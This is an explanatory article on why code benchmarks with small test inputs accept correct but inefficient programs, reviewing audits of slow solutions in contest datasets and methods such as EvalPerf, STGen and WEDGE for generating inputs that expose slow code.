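# Slow programs that pass correctness tests: how small test inputs hide inefficient code, and whether code rewards should check speed

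## Why small test inputs cannot tell a slow program from a fast one

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can write a program from a description in ordinary language. Researchers usually judge the program by running it on inputs whose correct outputs they already know. An input paired with its expected output is a correctness test, and a collection of these tests is a test suite. A program passes a test if its output matches the expected one, and it counts as correct if it passes every test in the suite.

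The result of this procedure doesn't depend on how long the program took or how much memory it used, as long as it finished. A program can pass every test and still be useless on realistic data because it takes hours when a better program takes a second.

### Tests, datasets and rewards

Running code to check it replaced an older habit of comparing its text with a reference answer. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) argued against comparing text because a great many differently written programs do the same job. Their dataset, HumanEval, has 164 problems they wrote by hand. Each includes the first line of a Python function, a short description of what the function should do, and tests, 7.7 on average.

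A model can write a different program each time it answers, so Chen and colleagues sampled many programs per problem and reported pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes all the tests. If c of n samples pass, their estimate for one problem is

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the chance that k samples drawn at random are all failures. The only fact about the programs that enters the formula is the number that passed. A fast program and a slow one add the same amount to c.

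*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena et al., 2021) introduced Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP). Crowdworkers with a basic knowledge of Python wrote its 974 short tasks, each with a solution and three tests. One task asks for a function that sorts a list by merge sort, a method whose running time grows only a little faster than the length of the list. Its three tests sort lists of eight, seven and five numbers. Any working sorting method passes, including the slow ones that beginners learn first, so the tests cannot show that a program uses merge sort.

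Programming contests are stricter because they limit a program's running time and memory. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes how a competitor reads a problem with a few small examples and submits a program, which a server then runs on hidden tests. In the paper's sample problem, from the contest site Codeforces, the limits are two seconds and 256 megabytes. The strings in that problem's example are two to six letters long, but the rules allow up to 100,000 letters. A naive method that solves the example may well run out of time on the hidden tests, as the contest organisers intend.

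Two large datasets draw on such contests. APPS has 10,000 problems, split evenly between training and testing. CodeContests, which Li and colleagues assembled to train and test their system AlphaCode, has 13,328 training problems. Both datasets include the problem statements, but not always the contests' full tests or limits.

Researchers also use these verdicts to train models. They usually train on APPS and keep MBPP for testing, according to *Dr. Boot* (2025), a study of how to train language models to repair programs. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several programs for a problem, a test harness runs each one to score it, and the training algorithm makes the model more likely to write programs like those that scored well. The simplest scheme is a correctness-only reward, which gives 1 to a program that passes every test and 0 to any other. Two passing programs earn the same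 reward whatever their speeds, so this reward does not directly push the model towards the faster one.

### What growth rates mean

A program's running time in seconds depends on the machine, so computer scientists compare programs by counting steps as a function of the input size, n. This may be the length of a list, the number of characters in a text or, for problems about a single number, the number itself. If the steps grow in proportion to n, doubling n doubles the work. If they grow as n², doubling n multiplies the work by four, and if they grow as n³, by eight. O(n²) means "grows no faster than n²" and Θ(n²) means "grows at the same rate as n²", with constant multiples ignored in both cases. A program is asymptotically slower than another if its running time grows at a faster rate, and the gap between the two then widens without limit as n increases.

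Memory use grows the same way. A table with one entry for every pair among n items has n² entries. Ten items need 100 entries, a negligible amount of memory, but 100,000 items need ten billion. At eight bytes each, those entries take up 80 gigabytes, roughly 300 times the memory limit in the Codeforces problem above.

Some programs' running time grows much faster than any fixed power of n. *How Efficient Is LLM-Generated Code?* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with HumanEval's problem 55, computing the n-th Fibonacci number. Each Fibonacci number is the sum of the two before it, so a function can compute it by calling itself twice, but the number of calls then grows exponentially with n. A loop that remembers the last two numbers needs about n steps, and a doubling method needs only about log n. The recursive version finishes at once for n = 10, where it makes 177 calls,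 but it makes about 41 billion for n = 50.

### A worked example: three numbers that sum to zero

HumanEval's problem 40 asks whether a list contains three elements that add up to zero. The direct solution uses three nested loops to check the sum of every group of three elements. This is a standard classroom program, and Princeton's teaching code includes a version that counts the zero-sum triples in a file of integers and prints how long the count took.

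Qiu and colleagues wrote a faster solution with two loops and a hash set, a data structure that takes about the same time to check for a value however many values it holds. The program fixes one number x and goes through the later numbers y in order. If y is already in the set, the answer is yes. Otherwise the program adds −x−y to the set, because a third number with that value would bring the sum to zero. After going through all the later numbers, it empties the set and moves on to the next x.

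The longest example in the problem's description is the list 2, 4, −5, 3, 9, 7. With x = 2, the program reaches 4 and stores −6, then reaches −5 and stores 3. When it reaches 3, it finds 3 in the set and stops with the right answer, since 2 − 5 + 3 = 0. The triple loop tries 2 and 4 with each of the four remaining numbers, then finds the answer when it tries 2 and −5 with 3. It checks five triples, while the program checks three pairs, so the two differ by only two steps on this input.

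Both programs stop early if they find such a triple, so they do their full work only when none exists. The table below gives the counts for that case. The last column is for the solution shipped with HumanEval+, a later edition of HumanEval with more tests. That solution's three loops each run over the whole list, so it tries every triple in every order.

| Length of list | Pairs (hash set) | Triples (nested loops) | Loop passes in the HumanEval+ solution |
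|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | 20 | 216 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 8,000 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | 1,000,000 |
| 2,000 | 1,999,000 | 1,331,334,000 | 8,000,000,000 |

The number of pairs is n(n−1)/2 and the number of triples is n(n−1)(n−2)/6, so there are (n−2)/3 times as many triples as pairs. For a list of six the factor is 1.3; for a list of 2,000 it is 666. (The program by Qiu and colleagues in fact skips the very last pair, which has no third number left to join it.)

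### Why the clock does not show the difference

Suppose Python runs about ten million of these steps per second. On 2,000 numbers with no zero-sum triple, the nested loops then take more than two minutes, and the hash-set program takes a fifth of a second. A hash-set step is slower than a plain addition and comparison, but even if it took five times as long, the hash-set program would finish in about a second.

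Under the same assumption, the two programs take two microseconds and one and a half on six numbers. Starting the Python interpreter typically takes ten milliseconds or more, about 20,000 times the difference between them, so timing the whole run measures almost entirely the start-up. The plain loops can even be faster, because creating and filling the set takes a little time. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Models for Efficient Code Generation*, remark that all complexities are "equal" when n is small, and point out that a recursive Fibonacci program is not necessarily slower than an efficient loop on the first few numbers.

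Timing only the function, without the start-up, still leaves noise in the measurement. Other processes, changes in the processor's clock speed and the state of its memory caches all affect the timing, and a short run gives these effects little time to average out. Liu and colleagues timed each of their collected programs five times on a desktop computer with no other necessary work running. The shorter the run, the more the five timings differed in proportion to their mean. Timings of larger programs vary too. Peng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *COFFE*, cite an earlier finding that two timings of the same code in the same environment can differ by a factor of 1.91. Variation that large would hide the difference between 20 steps and 15. Qiu and colleagues left 22 of HumanEval's 164 problems out of their efficiency benchmark because the work in them does not grow with the input. They did this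 partly because hardware fluctuations would dominate the timings.

Repeating the six-number test a million times would average out the timing noise and give a good estimate of how the two programs compare on six numbers. We would still learn almost nothing about how they compare on 2,000 numbers, because the factor of 666 comes from how the work grows with input size, and six numbers are too few to show that growth. Large inputs would be needed even if the clock were perfectly accurate.

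### Why size alone is not enough

A large input can also be an easy one. In the three-number problem, if the list is 2,000 integers drawn at random between −1,000 and 1,000, the nested loops will usually find a zero-sum triple and stop within several thousand of a possible 1.33 billion steps. To force the full search, the list must contain no such triple, as when all 2,000 numbers are positive.

Testing whether a number is prime has the same problem. The simplest correct program divides n by 2, 3, 4 and so on and stops at the first divisor it finds. Half of all integers are even, and about 88 in 100 have a divisor between 2 and 99, so on a random large number the program usually stops within 100 divisions. Liu and colleagues note that it is slow on large primes. A version that tries every smaller number makes about a million divisions on 1,000,003, which is prime, but only one on 1,000,004.

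Qiu and colleagues describe another case, searching for a short text (the pattern) inside a longer one. The brute-force method places the pattern at each position of the text and compares letter by letter until it finds a difference. In random text the first letter usually differs, so the total work grows only as the sum of the two lengths, as it does for a good algorithm. But if the text is 100,000 copies of the letter a and the pattern is 999 copies of a followed by a b, the method compares all 1,000 letters at each of 99,001 positions, because only the last letter differs. That makes about 99 million comparisons, against roughly 104,000 for random text of the same length in a 26-letter alphabet. In the worst case the work grows as the product of the two lengths.

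Exposing a slow program takes a performance-stressing input, which is a valid input that is large or specially built so that an inefficient program uses far more time or memory on it than an efficient one. Which inputs qualify depends on the task, and often on the slow method that a programmer is likely to choose.

Qiu and colleagues measured the effect on the primality problem, number 31 in HumanEval. They scored programs so that 1 means as fast as their expert's solution and 0 means wrong or far too slow. The plain division program scored 0.91 with randomly generated tests, but only 0.17 with tests from a generator their expert had written. One problem and two programs cannot show how common the effect is, but the mechanism is simple enough that it is likely wherever easy inputs are plentiful.

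### Where the small inputs come from

Most test suites have small inputs because their makers wanted to catch wrong answers. Peng and colleagues explain that correctness tests aim to cover corner cases and reveal errors of logic, and short inputs are usually better for that. An empty list, a list with one element or a list with a repeated element is more likely to break a faulty program than a thousand ordinary numbers. A person who writes tests by hand must also know the right answer, and can check it by eye for six numbers but not for 2,000. Austin and colleagues asked their crowdworkers for three tests of "semantic correctness", and their instructions did not mention speed. Short tests also suit MBPP because, as *Dr. Boot* notes, the tests are part of the prompt that the model reads. A list of 2,000 numbers would be far longer than the one-sentence task it accompanied.

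The hidden tests for contest problems do include inputs that slow programs cannot handle in time, but many of those tests never reach the datasets. Codeforces shows its hidden tests on its result pages after a contest ends, but Li and colleagues found that it cuts off tests longer than about 400 characters. That is enough room for about 200 one-digit numbers separated by spaces, whereas a list of 2,000 numbers takes at least 3,999 characters. Anyone who collects tests from the site therefore misses the complete long tests, which are the ones that test speed in problems about lists, strings and networks. Problems about a single number are less affected, because a ten-digit prime takes only ten characters and a test that contains it can be shown in full.

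Li and colleagues made up for missing tests by altering existing ones. They flipped bits, raised or lowered integers at random, and swapped or changed characters in strings. They kept a new input only if 30 correct solutions all gave the same output for it. Adding these inputs and removing problems with too few tests raised the average from 12.4 to 203.7 tests per problem. Wrong programs became much rarer among the accepted ones, but Li and colleagues report that many slow programs still passed. This is unsurprising, because none of the edits is designed to make a list or a string longer.

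Language models can also write tests, but they struggle to write long inputs. A model can handle only a limited number of tokens, the units of text it reads and writes, at once. Liu and colleagues point out that a very demanding input can exceed that limit. Even when an input fits, models have trouble keeping to the required structure over a long stretch. Peng and colleagues explain that the first line of an input in contest problems often gives the number of lines that follow. If a model writes 2,000 on that line and then produces only 1,998 more lines, the test is invalid. The solution is to have the model write a short program that generates the input.

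Long running times are another reason to keep test inputs small. A test that takes a slow program two minutes adds that delay every time someone runs it on such a program. Peng and colleagues observe that traditional test-generation methods, which execute the program many times, become too time-consuming when the inputs are heavy.

### Slow positives and false positives

Li and colleagues name two kinds of faulty program that can pass a weak test suite. A false positive gives a wrong answer on some valid input. A slow positive gives correct answers but would exceed the task's intended time or memory limits.

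Random tests accept two flawed programs for the primality problem. The plain division program is right for every number, but it is slow. The Fermat test is fast, but it relies on the theorem that if p is prime and a is not a multiple of p, then a raised to the power p−1 leaves the remainder 1 when divided by p. The converse is false, so the test gets some numbers wrong. Certain composite numbers, the smallest of them 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, pass this check for every a that shares no factor with them. They are so rare that random tests are unlikely to contain one. In the experiment by Qiu and colleagues, the Fermat program scored 1.25 under random tests, which made it look faster than the expert's solution, and 0.00 under the expert's tests.

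False positives and slow positives therefore need different remedies. More tests, including more unusual ones, reduce false positives, and they can all be small. But a thousand extra lists of six numbers would not reject the nested loops in problem 40, because the loops give the right answer on every list. Rejecting a slow positive requires both a performance-stressing input and a rule about time or memory. Without an intended limit, a slow program violates no requirement. When Li and colleagues checked accepted programs by hand, they gave no rate of slow solutions for HumanEval because most of its problems set no time constraint.

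A program can be slow in two ways. The nested loops of problem 40 are asymptotically slower than the hash set, meaning the gap grows with the size of the input. The HumanEval+ solution, which tries every triple in every order, is slower than the loops that try each triple once by only a constant factor. It makes 6.2 times as many loop passes at 100 numbers, 6.0 times as many at 2,000, and about six times as many beyond that. Constant-factor slowdowns like this come from how a programmer implements a method. For example, HumanEval's problem 98, which counts the capital vowels at every other position of a string, takes time proportional to the string's length however one writes it, but Qiu and colleagues found that a well-chosen built-in Python function does it much faster than straightforward counting.

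A constant factor can still matter. Li and colleagues note that some hard contest problems can be solved within the time limit only in a fast language such as C++, and a Python program that does the same steps fails. A faster language or machine can make up for a constant factor at every input size, but not for a difference in growth. Judging by step counts, a computer 666 times as fast would let the nested loops match the hash set on a list of 2,000 numbers, but they would take twice as long as the hash set on a list of 4,000.

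## How often test suites accept slow programs

### The AlphaCode audit

Li and colleagues published the earliest count of slow positives in 2022, in the paper that introduced CodeContests. They used a model with one billion parameters, the second smallest of their five. For each dataset, they randomly chose 50 problems the model had solved and examined one accepted program per problem by hand. They reported the share of programs that were wrong and the share that were either wrong or too slow. The last two columns below are calculated from those shares.

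| Dataset | Tests per problem | Wrong | Wrong or slow | Right but slow | Slow share of the right programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21.0 | 60% | 70% | 10% | 25% |
| CodeContests, raw | 12.4 | 62% | 88% | 26% | 68% |
| CodeContests, final | 203.7 | 4% | 46% | 42% | 44% |

Of the 50 accepted programs in the final version of CodeContests, 2 were wrong, 21 were correct but slow, and 27 were correct and fast enough. In the raw version, before Li and colleagues added tests, 31 were wrong, 13 were correct but slow, and 6 were correct and fast enough. The slow counts come from subtracting the wrong programs from those classed as "wrong or slow".

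The extra tests removed most of the wrong programs, so slow ones made up more of what was left, rising from 13 to 21. The extra tests did not let more slow programs in, because adding tests can only make a suite stricter. Among the programs with right answers, the slow share fell from 13 of 19 to 21 of 48. The new tests may therefore have caught some slow programs too, but with samples this small the fall could be chance. Li and colleagues also dropped problems with too few tests, so the two samples come from somewhat different sets of problems.

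Fifty programs per dataset give a rough estimate. The standard 95% interval is about 29% to 56% for the 21 slow programs out of 50 in CodeContests, and 4% to 21% for the 5 out of 50 in APPS. The audit also covers a single small model, which wrote a million programs for each CodeContests problem and 10,000 for each APPS problem. Li and colleagues note that drawing fewer samples tends to lower the false-positive rate. With a million attempts, a model can pass the tests on problems it cannot really solve, and the passing program is then likely to be flawed. This may partly explain the difference between APPS and CodeContests.

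At least one later paper misreports this result. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025), which describes a method for generating better contest tests, says that 46% of the programs that pass CodeContests' tests are correct but too slow. That figure includes the 4% that were incorrect, so 42% were correct but too slow.

### Why edited tests catch wrong programs but miss slow ones

The random edits that produced CodeContests' extra tests work well for catching wrong answers. Changing one number in a list may create a repeated value or a negative total, which a faulty program may handle incorrectly. But the list stays the same length, so the new test may be no better at exposing slow programs.

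The lists were already short before they were edited, because of Codeforces' cut-off. A complete test could hold at most about 200 numbers. At the ten million steps per second assumed earlier, a program that takes n² steps would process that many in 0.004 seconds. One that takes n³ steps would need 0.8 seconds, still within the two-second limit of the paper's sample problem. Edited copies of such a list would catch programs whose work grows exponentially, but few other slow programs.

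Making an input larger takes several consistent changes. For example, if the first line gives the length of a list, raising that number without adding items makes the input invalid. The 30 correct programs that had to agree on every new test would probably crash or disagree on such an input, and Li and colleagues would have discarded it.

Some programs are slow only on inputs that are large and also have a special shape. He and colleagues give an example that uses trees, in which every item except the root is attached to another item by a link of some length. The task is to add up the distances from all the items to the root. A naive program walks the whole path for each item, so its work grows as the number of items times the depth of the tree. In a randomly generated tree, the depth grows only as the logarithm of the number of items, so the program is fast. If the tree is a single chain,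 the work grows as the square of the number of items. With 100,000 items, the program takes about five billion steps on a chain, compared with somewhat over a million on a typical random tree. Editing a few numbers in a small tree will not produce a long chain.

### Slow solutions in the datasets themselves

People also write slow positives. Qiu and colleagues ran the canonical solutions that ship with HumanEval on the larger, specially built inputs of their efficiency benchmark, ENAMEL. Of the canonical solutions to ENAMEL's 142 problems, 34 (24%) exceeded the time limit, as did 27 (19%) of the HumanEval+ solutions. The researchers also found that 11 of the HumanEval solutions and 4 of the HumanEval+ solutions were wrong.

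The slow solutions are usually the obvious ones. In problem 109, a program must decide whether rotating a list, by moving items from its end to its front, can put it in non-decreasing order. The HumanEval+ solution checks every rotation, which takes up to about n² steps for a list of n items. A faster program goes through the list once and counts the places where the next number is smaller, treating the first number as the one after the last. A rotation can sort the list exactly when there is at most one such place. For example, 3, 4, 5, 1, 2 has one, between 5 and 1, and moving 1 and 2 to the front sorts it.

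Problem 36 is to count the 7s in all the numbers below n that are divisible by 11 or 13. The HumanEval+ solution goes through every number below n, so it checks a billion numbers when n is one billion. The expert's solution builds up the count digit by digit, so its work grows with the number of digits in n, and for the same n it processes about ten digits.

These solutions are slow by ENAMEL's standard, which sets the time limit at a multiple of the expert solution's running time. HumanEval sets no limit for most problems, and its solution for rotating a list is fast enough for someone who only rotates short lists. Still, a model that copied one of the 34 would pass HumanEval's tests and time out on ENAMEL's.

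### Slow programs that contest judges accepted

Contest organisers write tests to stop slow programs, so slow programs that pass them are better evidence of how hard such programs are to catch. During a Codeforces contest, competitors can "hack" one another's accepted programs by submitting an input they expect the program to fail on. They gain points for a successful hack and lose points for a failed one.

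*Codehacks* (Hort and Moonen, 2025) contains records of 1,002,339 hack attempts. In 31.4% of them the attacked program gave a wrong answer, and in 9.1% it exceeded the time limit. The paper reports 393,382 successful hacks as 42.1% of all attempts, but that count is 39.2% of the total. Wrong answers and time-limit failures alone add up to 40.5%, so either the count or some of the percentages must be wrong. The discrepancy matters little here, since time-limit failures make up 22% or 23% of successful hacks, depending on which total is used.

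That figure is a share of successful attacks, and the share of accepted programs that are slow could be much higher or lower. Attackers choose which programs to target, and they may find it easier to provoke wrong answers than timeouts, or the reverse. Hort and Moonen also point out that some of the attacked programs may have been run on only a small initial set of tests.

The published dataset probably contains fewer time-limit hacks than the full record. Hort and Moonen left out 104,765 successful hacks that nobody could reproduce because Codeforces' data service shortens long inputs. They note that forcing a timeout often takes as many lines of input as the rules allow. Many of the missing hacks therefore probably exposed slow programs. The tests missing from CodeContests were also the long ones.

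A complete set of official tests can also miss faults. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model called ARBITER to judge contest programs and to write inputs that break the faulty ones. When they tried it on problems from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad (USACO) contests, it broke a program that had scored full marks on the official tests.

The problem concerns cows that play a version of rock-paper-scissors, each with a fixed strategy. The program solves the main part efficiently, but then, for each group of c cows that share a strategy, it runs a loop c² times. ARBITER first compared the program's answers with those of a brute-force solver on batches of 2,000 random cases and found no error. To test running time, it then gave all 200,000 cows the same strategy. The right answer is zero, because every game is a tie, but the loop runs 200,000² times, or 4 × 10¹⁰.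 Even at a billion passes per second, that takes 40 seconds. Deng and colleagues confirmed that the input was valid and that the program exceeded the time limit.

A group of 30,000 cows would add only about a second at that speed. The official tests could therefore have included large inputs and even fairly large groups without exposing the loop.

Across four sets of faulty programs, between 11.8% and 29.9% of ARBITER's successful attacks made the program exceed the time limit, and between 65.1% and 77.1% made it give a wrong answer. One set consists of 1,046 programs that had passed the standard tests of another contest site, the Universal Online Judge, before its users found inputs that broke them. The time-limit range is in line with the 22% or 23% from Codeforces, though it also depends on which faults ARBITER is good at finding.

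Some auditors deliberately exclude slow programs. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) had AI coding agents write new tests for 106 problems from the Japanese contest site AtCoder. Using one agent's tests, they confirmed faults in 589 of 20,375 accepted programs (2.9%). Of these, 545 gave wrong answers and 44 crashed. They excluded time-limit failures because they could not recover what the problem's author had intended, and so could not say whether a slow accepted program was faulty. The 2.9% therefore covers only false positives and is not evidence that slow positives are rare. Uncertainty about intent is a reasonable concern when a program runs slightly over the limit on someone else's machine, but much less so for a program like the USACO one, which needs tens of billions of steps where the rest of its method needs far fewer.

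### Later audits that count slow and wrong programs together

Since 2025, several groups have checked the tests in contest datasets on a much larger scale than Li and colleagues did, but most report a single error rate for all incorrect programs. *AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) collected 195,988 human submissions to 7,538 problems, half of them correct according to the official verdict, and measured what share of the incorrect ones each dataset's tests accepted. The share was 7.7% for CodeContests, 8.6% for its successor CodeContests+, 11.5% for TACO, 12.1% for the tests by He and colleagues, and 3.7% for tests made with AutoCode. The incorrect submissions include programs that are too slow, but the paper does not report how many of the accepted ones were slow.

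The 7.7% for CodeContests can't be compared directly with the 46% in the AlphaCode audit, because Zhou and colleagues divide by all the incorrect programs, while Li and colleagues divide by all the accepted ones. The share of accepted programs that are incorrect also depends on how many of the submitted programs are correct. CodeContests' tests rejected 46.3% of the correct submissions, so out of 100 correct and 100 incorrect programs they would accept about 54 and 8, and roughly one accepted program in eight would be incorrect. If only one program in ten were correct, as may happen when a weak model tries hard problems, 56% of the accepted programs would be incorrect at the same error rates.

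An experiment by Zhou and colleagues also gives indirect evidence about speed. AutoCode generates tests in three ways, one of which builds inputs to make slow algorithms time out. On 720 recent Codeforces problems, with programs written by language models, leaving out those inputs raised the share of bad programs accepted from 1.3% to 1.4%, a change within the 0.2-point margin of error. Few of the programs may have been slow, or AutoCode's large random inputs may have been enough to catch most of the slow ones.

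He and colleagues give separate figures for slow programs, but only for those that official judges rejected. Of the rejected programs written by people, 14.9% had exceeded the time limit, compared with 30.0% of those written by three language models. He and colleagues suggest that less skilled programmers more often write code that is correct but inefficient. The comparison is loose because the human programs came from 800 Codeforces problems and the model programs from a different set of 1,253 problems, which included some from AtCoder. A judge's verdict can also depend on which test a program fails first, as Deng and colleagues note, so a program recorded as too slow may also give wrong answers.

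He and colleagues report precision, the share of accepted programs that the official judge also accepts, and it varied widely with the model and the problem. With CodeContests' tests, or tests made the same way, precision for a model with seven billion parameters was 93% on the easiest problems and 11% on the hardest. It averaged 52% over four levels of difficulty, so about half of the accepted programs were bad, close to the 46% in the 2022 AlphaCode audit. For GPT-4o, a stronger model, the average was 85%, so the AlphaCode figure is a poor guide to what a stronger model's accepted programs look like. Both slow and wrong programs lower precision, so it can't be used to tell what fraction of the bad programs are slow.

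For ARBITER's training data, Deng and colleagues gathered 7,950 model-written programs that had scored between 76 and 99 out of 100. Of these, 3,107 (39%) had failed by exceeding the time limit. The researchers chose the programs by score, so this is not a random sample. Slow programs are likely to score in this range because they can pass all the small tests and fail only the few heavy ones. Such a program would pass if the dataset lost those few tests.

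Like AutoCode's audit, those in *CodeContests+* (2025), *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) and *CodeHacker* (2026) don't separate incorrect programs by how they fail. All three score tests by the true negative rate, the share of incorrect programs that the tests reject. Separating the programs would take little extra work, because Codeforces labels each rejected submission with the kind of error, including exceeded time and memory limits. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) uses these labels for a collection of 100,000 incorrect submissions. An auditor could report how many of the programs labeled as exceeding the time limit each set of tests accepts.

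*AlgoBench* (2026) reports both the usual pass rate and the fraction of programs that are correct and also achieve a required growth rate in running time. Even recent models wrote programs that passed the tests but missed the required growth rate.

Some evaluations still use only a few small tests. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026) runs each program on at most three public tests, with a limit of five seconds per test, and treats a timeout as a sign of an inefficient algorithm. At ten million steps per second, a program that takes n² steps would need an input of about 7,000 items to exceed that limit, far more than the few letters in the Codeforces example described earlier.

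## How inputs that expose slow programs are made

A person who knows a problem well can write a generator for it, a short program that produces inputs that stress performance. Contest organisers do this, and Qiu and colleagues had an expert write the generators for ENAMEL, which tests programs at graded levels of input size. Writing generators for hundreds of problems takes a lot of expert time, so several research groups have had language models do most of the work.

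### A generator with a size setting

Liu and colleagues call their method Synthesizing a Synthesizer. A model receives a task and a correct solution, then writes a Python function that takes one number, the scale, and returns an input for the task. A larger scale should give a more demanding input. Liu and colleagues used the method to build a benchmark, EvalPerf, from the tasks in HumanEval+ and MBPP+, the matching extension of MBPP.

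The prompt includes worked examples for the model to imitate. In the one printed in the paper, the task is to check whether a number is prime. After the correct solution come four short answers: what the input looks like, how the running time grows, how the memory use grows, and what kind of input would be slow. The last answer is "Large prime numbers", and the generator follows from it. It starts at the scale and counts down until it reaches a prime, so a scale of 1,000 gives 997. A generator that only made the number bigger would return 1,000, which the simplest program rejects after one division. (The example gives the running time as O(n), although the solution's loop stops near the square root of n. The slip does no harm, because large primes are the slow inputs either way.)

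For each task, Liu and colleagues had DeepSeekCoder, an open model with 33 billion parameters, write 16 input generators. They sampled 50 programs from each of 21 open models and kept those that passed the tests as a pool of correct solutions. They ran each generator at scales of 2, 4, 8 and so on, and tested the pool on the resulting inputs. They stopped when any solution took 20 seconds or used 16 gigabytes of memory, and they discarded generators that crashed or produced unusable inputs.

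Doubling the input reaches the limit quickly. At the ten million steps per second assumed earlier, a primality program that tries dividing by every smaller number takes 13 seconds on a prime near 2²⁷ (about 134 million) and 27 seconds on one about twice as large. A program that stops at the square root does about 11,600 divisions on the smaller prime and finishes in roughly a thousandth of a second.

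The weakness of this rule is that the slowest program in the pool limits the input size for all the others. If the pool for the Fibonacci task contains the recursive program, the largest usable input is n = 32, because at n = 64 that program would make 34 trillion calls and run for more than a month. At n = 32, it makes seven million calls, while a loop takes about 32 steps and the doubling method about five. This input exposes the recursive program but is far too small to separate the other two.

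Liu and colleagues report that their inputs are 4.8 times as "performance-exercising" as earlier ones. This figure compares numbers of tasks, not running times. They compared their inputs with the heaviest existing tests in HumanEval+ and MBPP+ on 342 tasks for which they had at least ten correct solutions. They first kept the tasks on which every solution needed more than 10,000 processor instructions, about as many as it takes to print "hello world". This left 271 tasks with the new inputs and 204 with the existing tests. They then kept only the tasks on which the solutions fell into at least four distinct speed groups, which left 121 tasks with the new inputs and 25 with the existing tests, a ratio of 4.8.

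The gap is much wider in the second count, so the main gain was in telling programs apart by speed, not in making them do more computation. The existing correctness tests are a weak baseline, though, and 221 of the 342 tasks still did not show four speed groups. Some of those tasks may leave little room for a slow solution.

### Stopping bad inputs before the expensive part

A generator that breaks a problem's rules wastes time, especially if the mistake shows up only after a long run. Peng and colleagues designed their method, STGen, to find such mistakes early.

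A model first writes assertions, which are statements that stop a program if a condition does not hold, for example that n lies between 1 and 20. Peng and colleagues call a problem's set of assertions a contract. STGen inserts the assertions into a reference solution one at a time and runs the existing correctness tests after each. The test inputs are valid, so an assertion that fails on one of them must be wrong, and the model writes another. In a single function, the assertions go at the top. In a contest program, which reads its input as it runs, they go directly after each read, or after the whole loop if the program reads in a loop.

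The model then writes the stress tests with the contract in its prompt. For a function, each test is a Python expression, such as one line that builds a list of a million random integers. For a contest program, each test is a generator function. STGen runs the reference solution, with its assertions, on every test. An invalid input fails an assertion near the start of the run, before the heavy computation, so only valid inputs go through a full run. The model uses the failed assertion to work out what to correct.

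Small tests can miss a wrong contract. For example, an assertion that a list has at most 100 items would accept every small test but reject every large one. If one assertion causes more than five conflicts, STGen gives a model the assertion, the failing inputs and the program, and asks whether the assertion or the inputs are wrong. STGen never rechecks an assertion the model has approved, so a mistaken approval would keep blocking good inputs.

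Peng and colleagues generated 20 tests per problem in this way and kept the five that took the most processor instructions to run. About 99% of STGen's tests ran without making the reference solution fail. For three simpler ways of prompting a model, the figure was 84% to 87% on functions and 65% to 95% on contest programs. Peng and colleagues call this figure accuracy, but an input can count as accurate and still be easy for slow code to handle.

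To see how well the tests separate fast programs from slow ones, they sampled 20 programs per problem from Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o and measured how much the instruction counts of each model's programs varied, as a percentage of the mean. For Llama 3.1, the variation rose from 19% with the original tests to 27% with the stress tests on functions, but only from 15.7% to 17.6% on contest programs. The gains for GPT-4o were similar, from 21% to 28% on functions and from 13.0% to 14.8% on contest programs. Two of the simpler methods, which had the model write out the input values directly, did worse than the original tests on contest programs, at 14.2% and 12.0% for Llama 3.1.

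The gains may be small partly because STGen aims mainly for large inputs. The paper's own example, a list of a million random integers between 1 and 100,000, is a heavy input for a sorting program. But a program that looks for a repeated value by comparing each number with all the later ones typically stops after about 100,000 comparisons out of a possible 500 billion, because values repeat so often in the list.

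### Finding the condition that makes a program slow

In *Synthesizing Performance Constraints for Evaluating and Improving Code Efficiency*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) start from the code of a particular program. They argue that a model can easily describe what would make one part of the program slow, such as a sorting routine receiving a list in reverse order, but that it is much harder to work out which input to the whole program would put the list in that order. Their system, WEDGE, uses a model to write the description and a fuzzer to search for the input. A fuzzer is a tool that makes many random changes to inputs and records how the program behaves.

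WEDGE starts with a correct program and its existing tests. It runs the program on each test, counts the instructions executed, and picks two similar inputs with very different counts. It also records how often each line ran on the two inputs. A model, GPT-4o in the experiments, receives all this along with the problem statement. The model identifies the lines that account for the difference and writes conditions on the program's variables that should hold in slow runs. It then turns each condition into an if-statement and inserts it into the program.

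These if-statements work because the fuzzer, AFL++, favours inputs that reach code no earlier input has reached, and makes further variations of them. Each inserted if-statement adds code that runs only when the slow condition holds. The first input to meet that condition therefore reaches new code, so AFL++ makes more variations of it.

By default, AFL++ flips bits and inserts bytes, which usually breaks the format of a contest input. The model therefore also writes a mutator, a function that changes an input while preserving its format and making the slow conditions more likely. WEDGE tests each mutator for three minutes and sends any error message back to the model so it can fix the mutator. AFL++ then runs for an hour on each program, with up to ten programs per problem.

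Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a Codeforces problem. A program is given a and b of up to 100 and c of up to 10,000, and must decide whether ax + by = c has a solution in non-negative whole numbers. One correct program tries values of x and y up to 10,000 each, as many as 100 million pairs, and stops when it finds a solution. When they applied the EvalPerf method to this problem, the resulting generator ignored its scale and always returned a = 99, b = 100 and c = 10,000. These values are almost the largest allowed, but 100 × 100 is 10,000, so a program that starts with x = 0 and counts y upwards finds a solution on its 101st try.

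One of WEDGE's conditions was that a and b differ by at most 5 and that neither divides c. This rules out the easy input above, but it doesn't guarantee a slow run. The values 99, 100 and 9,899 meet the condition, but the program finds the solution x = 1, y = 98 early. With 99, 100 and 9,701 there is no solution, so the program has to go through all the pairs. The hard value of c is smaller than the easy one, so a generator that only pushes values towards the limits would miss it. The condition narrows the search, but the fuzzer still has to find the slow inputs among the inputs that meet it. Over 810 programs, inputs that met WEDGE's conditions were on average 38.6 times as slow as inputs that did not.

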